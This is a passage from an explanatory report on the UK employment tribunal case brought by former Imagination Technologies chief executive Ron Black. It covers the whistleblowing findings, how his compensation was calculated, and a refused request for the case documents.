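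Canyon Bridge put another $37 million into Imagination during 2026, and Imagination's directors said they could raise more from shareholders if necessary. Imagination therefore relies on Canyon Bridge's money, much as Canyon Bridge relied on its Chinese backers in 2020. But Fortress now has influence over Imagination too, because a lender is usually in a strong position to ask for changes when a company cannot meet the conditions of its loan.

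## Why was Ron Black dismissed, and what did the tribunal decide?

Black sued Imagination, the three Canyon Bridge partners and another company, IMG Technologies LLC, in an employment tribunal in Watford. On 5 December 2024 the tribunal ruled that Imagination had dismissed him mainly because he had made protected disclosures. On 26 January 2026 it awarded him $1,997,257, less than 1% of what he says he claimed.

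### The legal test

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or risk that British law forbids an employer to punish a worker for making. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, the worker must pass on information and reasonably believe both that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. The wrongdoing need not have happened yet if it is likely to happen.

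The law still protects a worker whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. The tribunal could therefore treat a warning about a move to China as protected without finding that anyone was going to carry out the move.

A dismissed whistleblower can bring two kinds of claim. One, described in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Court of Appeal finds employer can be vicariously liable for the detriment*, is automatic unfair dismissal under section 103A of the Act, which requires the disclosure to be the only or principal reason for the dismissal. The other is a claim for detriment, meaning harm that someone does to a worker because of a disclosure. The disclosure only needs to have had a "material influence" on the decision, according to Bird & Bird's *Frontline UK Employment Law Update Edition 41 2025* (2025), and the worker can also get compensation for injury to feelings.

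Since 2013, whistleblowers have also been able to hold co-workers personally liable for detriment, as lawyers in a later case explain in *Respondents Case Rice v Wicked Vision Ltd*. This is probably why Black sued Bingham, Kao and Kuo by name.

Black won both claims. The stricter test mattered because an ordinary unfair dismissal claim required two years' service in 2020, and he had served about 15 months. If the panel had decided that his conduct was the main reason, he would have lost the unfair dismissal claim, however badly the directors had treated him.

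### What Black had disclosed

The tribunal issued its liability judgment in redacted form on 13 January 2025 and restated its main findings in its written reasons of March 2026. Those reasons and two short press reports are the only known sources for the content of the disclosures it upheld, and none of them gives a full list.

*Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* (Lennox, 2024) reports that Black had warned about the risks of moving Imagination's headquarters to China in return for investment. *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports* (Flaherty) also mentions disclosures about a move to China, and potential concerns about Peter Kuo. In its later reasons, the panel confirmed that Black had made disclosures about Kuo, but not what he had said.

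The warning about the headquarters is some evidence that a move had come up inside the company, since Black needed a reasonable basis for his belief, but it doesn't show that China Reform had decided on one. The request that Black says he received in the Beijing teahouse was a separate matter and concerned the engineers' knowledge.

The panel had to decide why the directors had dismissed Black, which did not require deciding whether China Reform controlled Imagination or whether the company's technology went to China after he left.

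### The directors' motives

The three partners had different reasons for dismissing Black, as the Employment Tribunals panel described them in March 2026.

Kuo had wanted Black removed for some time, at least partly because of the disclosures about himself. He neither liked nor trusted him and had not supported him for some months.

Kao was neither fully supportive nor fully resistant, and he had changed his mind because of some of Black's actions. He was upset about Black's actions with the other executives. He said he had lost faith in Black and could not work with him again.

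Bingham had been on good terms with Black until 9 April and was willing to keep him. The panel concluded that Bingham had "'read the room' incorrectly" and lacked the other two partners' support. He sided with them to keep the board united and because of pressure from China Reform.

The panel mentioned this pressure only briefly, without saying who applied it, what they said or when. It also did not say why China Reform wanted Black gone. The investor may have objected to his disclosures, or simply been angry that he had helped defeat its nominations. But the finding concerns the partner who had been most inclined to keep Black.

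The panel also found that Black's conduct on 6 April provided secondary reasons for his dismissal. He had co-ordinated the executives' resignations, caused bad publicity and exposed the company to possible outside scrutiny. He had also set the directors against one another and made trouble for Imagination with Canyon Bridge and China Reform.

The panel found that the disclosures were the primary reason for Black's dismissal, although it directly linked only Kuo's motives to them. It relied heavily on Bingham's first reaction. Because Bingham had been willing to keep Black after the resignations, the panel thought the other problems "appeared to be surmountable". The panel said it would not have reached this finding if Black's conduct had been serious enough to end his employment by itself.

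This reasoning is plausible, but it explains Kuo's decision better than Kao's, because Kao's stated objection was to what Black had done with the executives. The two kinds of reason were also hard to separate, because Black had warned about Chinese influence and then resigned in protest at it. A director who was angry about the resignation may have been angry about the warnings too.

### The missing procedure

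Acas, the public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, publishes a code of practice on disciplinary procedures. If an employer unreasonably fails to follow it, a tribunal can increase the compensation by up to 25%.

Imagination's side accepted that it had not followed the code, but argued that the code was not appropriate for someone so senior. The panel called this a "fundamental misunderstanding" and said the code applied whatever an employee's salary or status.

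The panel thought the company could quite easily have arranged a fair process. It could have suspended Black while it investigated, and asked someone from a related company or its legal advisers to conduct the process. The panel thought this might even have avoided the tribunal case. It could not see how the company's handling "could have been worse at all", and gave the full 25%.

### The dismissal of Black's wife

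Black's wife also worked for Imagination, and the directors, who were concerned about confidentiality, dismissed her too. The panel found that they did so because of her relationship with Black and his dismissal over the disclosures. It accepted that there had been no grounds to dismiss her, and nobody had complained about her work.

This counted as a detriment to Black because it reduced the household's income. But the lost salary was hers, so the panel had to decide how much of it he had lost. It valued her annual package at £202,000, made up of £150,000 in salary, a £7,000 car allowance and a £45,000 bonus. The couple paid their earnings into a joint account, and the panel treated half of her pay as his.

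The tribunal then allowed six months' loss, because it thought she would probably have left when he did. Half of £202,000 a year is £101,000, or £50,500 for six months.

### How the panel worked out the award

The six-month limit was the most important decision about the money. In its liability judgment, the tribunal had found that Black would have left by about October 2020 anyway as a "bad leaver", a term in executive contracts for someone who leaves in circumstances that usually mean they lose shares or other benefits. Flaherty reported that the tribunal had found serious strategic differences between Black and some of the directors.

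Black had asked for his job back, but withdrew the request when the panel explained the limit.

The two sides agreed on the figures for Black's lost earnings, notice pay and injury to feelings. The panel had to decide how much bonus he would have received if he had stayed another six months, and treated this as two separate amounts.

The first was his ordinary annual bonus, for which he had already received 100% of his salary for 2019. In a planning document he wrote in November 2019, he had suggested that the best performers get bonuses of between 1.5 and 2 times their salary. The panel accepted that the board had approved this document, although the board kept no minutes. The panel thought Black would have persuaded Bingham to raise his bonus to 1.5 times his salary, and that Bingham would have persuaded the other directors. That was worth another $250,000, which implies a salary of $500,000.

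The other was a special bonus for the Apple agreement. Black had asked for $3 million, and Bingham had told him he was thinking of $1 million to $3 million. The panel thought Black would have got no more than $1 million, and had no more than a one-third chance of getting it within six months, so it awarded $333,333. It cited Bingham's praise for Black's work on the deal, which he gave when speaking to MPs after the dismissal, as evidence that he would have supported a payment.

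| Part of the award | Amount | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' lost earnings | $236,183 | +25%, then −20% |
| Twelve months' notice pay | $472,366 | +25%, then −20% |
| Bonuses | $583,333 | +25%, then −20% |
| Injury to feelings | £27,000 | None |
| His share of his wife's lost pay | £50,500 | None |
| Basic award, a small sum set by law | £807 | −20% |

The 20% reduction reflected Black's share of the blame for his dismissal. The panel kept this separate from the 25% increase because Black's conduct came before the directors decided to skip the procedure and did not excuse that decision. The two adjustments cancel out (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the three dollar amounts stay the same and total $1,291,882.

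The sterling amounts come to about £78,100 after the small reduction in the basic award. Converted at about $1.36 to the pound, they bring the total to roughly $1.4 million. The two sides agreed on a final figure of $1,997,257, which took account of the exchange rate and Black's tax liability (Employment Tribunal, 2026). The January judgment does not show the calculation, but tax presumably accounts for most of the remaining $600,000.

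### The $257 million claim

Black told MPs in May 2026 that his "total statement of loss" in the case was $257 million (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The award was about 0.8% of that. Press reports gave similar figures for the claim, $220 million in Flaherty and about £200 million in Harold's *A new CEO, a cleared deck*.

Black did not break the figure down for the MPs. It cannot have been mostly salary, because earning it at $500,000 a year would have taken more than 500 years. Most of it was probably the value he put on shares or some other stake in Imagination. If so, the finding that he would soon have left as a bad leaver may have removed most of the claim.

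Black also told the MPs that stopping the takeover had required somebody "willing to walk away from a quarter of a billion dollars". The figure was his own estimate of his loss, and he implied that he would otherwise have received the money. The panel's findings do not support that, because the panel expected him to leave within six months even if the directors had not dismissed him in April.

In 2024 the panel decided why Black was dismissed. It limited his compensation because of what it thought would have happened next, so the small award does not weaken that finding.

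There is no sign that either side appealed. The usual deadline is 42 days after the tribunal sends its written reasons, which in this case was 21 April 2026. Harold described the dispute as closed, and Ingham did not mention an appeal when she reported the award of about £1.5 million in October 2026. The panel made the award, although the two sides agreed on several of the figures and Harold called the outcome a settlement.

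Harold also suggested that the claim may have made buyers hesitate while Canyon Bridge was trying to sell Imagination, because they would have had to allow for the risk of a very large payment.

### The dispute over the case documents

Black told the MPs he sued mainly to put on record confidential information he had not been free to discuss. He said some of it had still not come out, although journalists had asked for it.

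In February 2025, UK-China Transparency, which was among those asking for documents, sent the tribunal a list of the ones it wanted. It did not attend the later hearing on its request, and the tribunal sent out its refusal on 29 April 2026. The next day the group asked for a reconsideration, which the Employment Tribunal (2026) refused on 8 May.

The judge, who had also chaired the panel in Black's case, applied a test from the Supreme Court case *Cape Intermediate Holdings v Dring*. An outsider seeking documents from a case must explain how access would advance open justice, which broadly means the public's ability to understand and check what courts do. The court then weighs that benefit against any harm from releasing them. The judge found that the group had not made the argument for open justice, so there was no benefit to weigh against harm.

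UK-China Transparency had argued that people needed the documents to understand the judgment. The judge replied that the group clearly understood the tribunal's decision already, because its own application described it in detail. This is a fairly narrow view of understanding, since a reader can know what the tribunal decided without being able to check the evidence.

The May decision covered only UK-China Transparency's request. The judge also listed *The Times* and *The Guardian* as applicants, but did not say what had happened to their requests.
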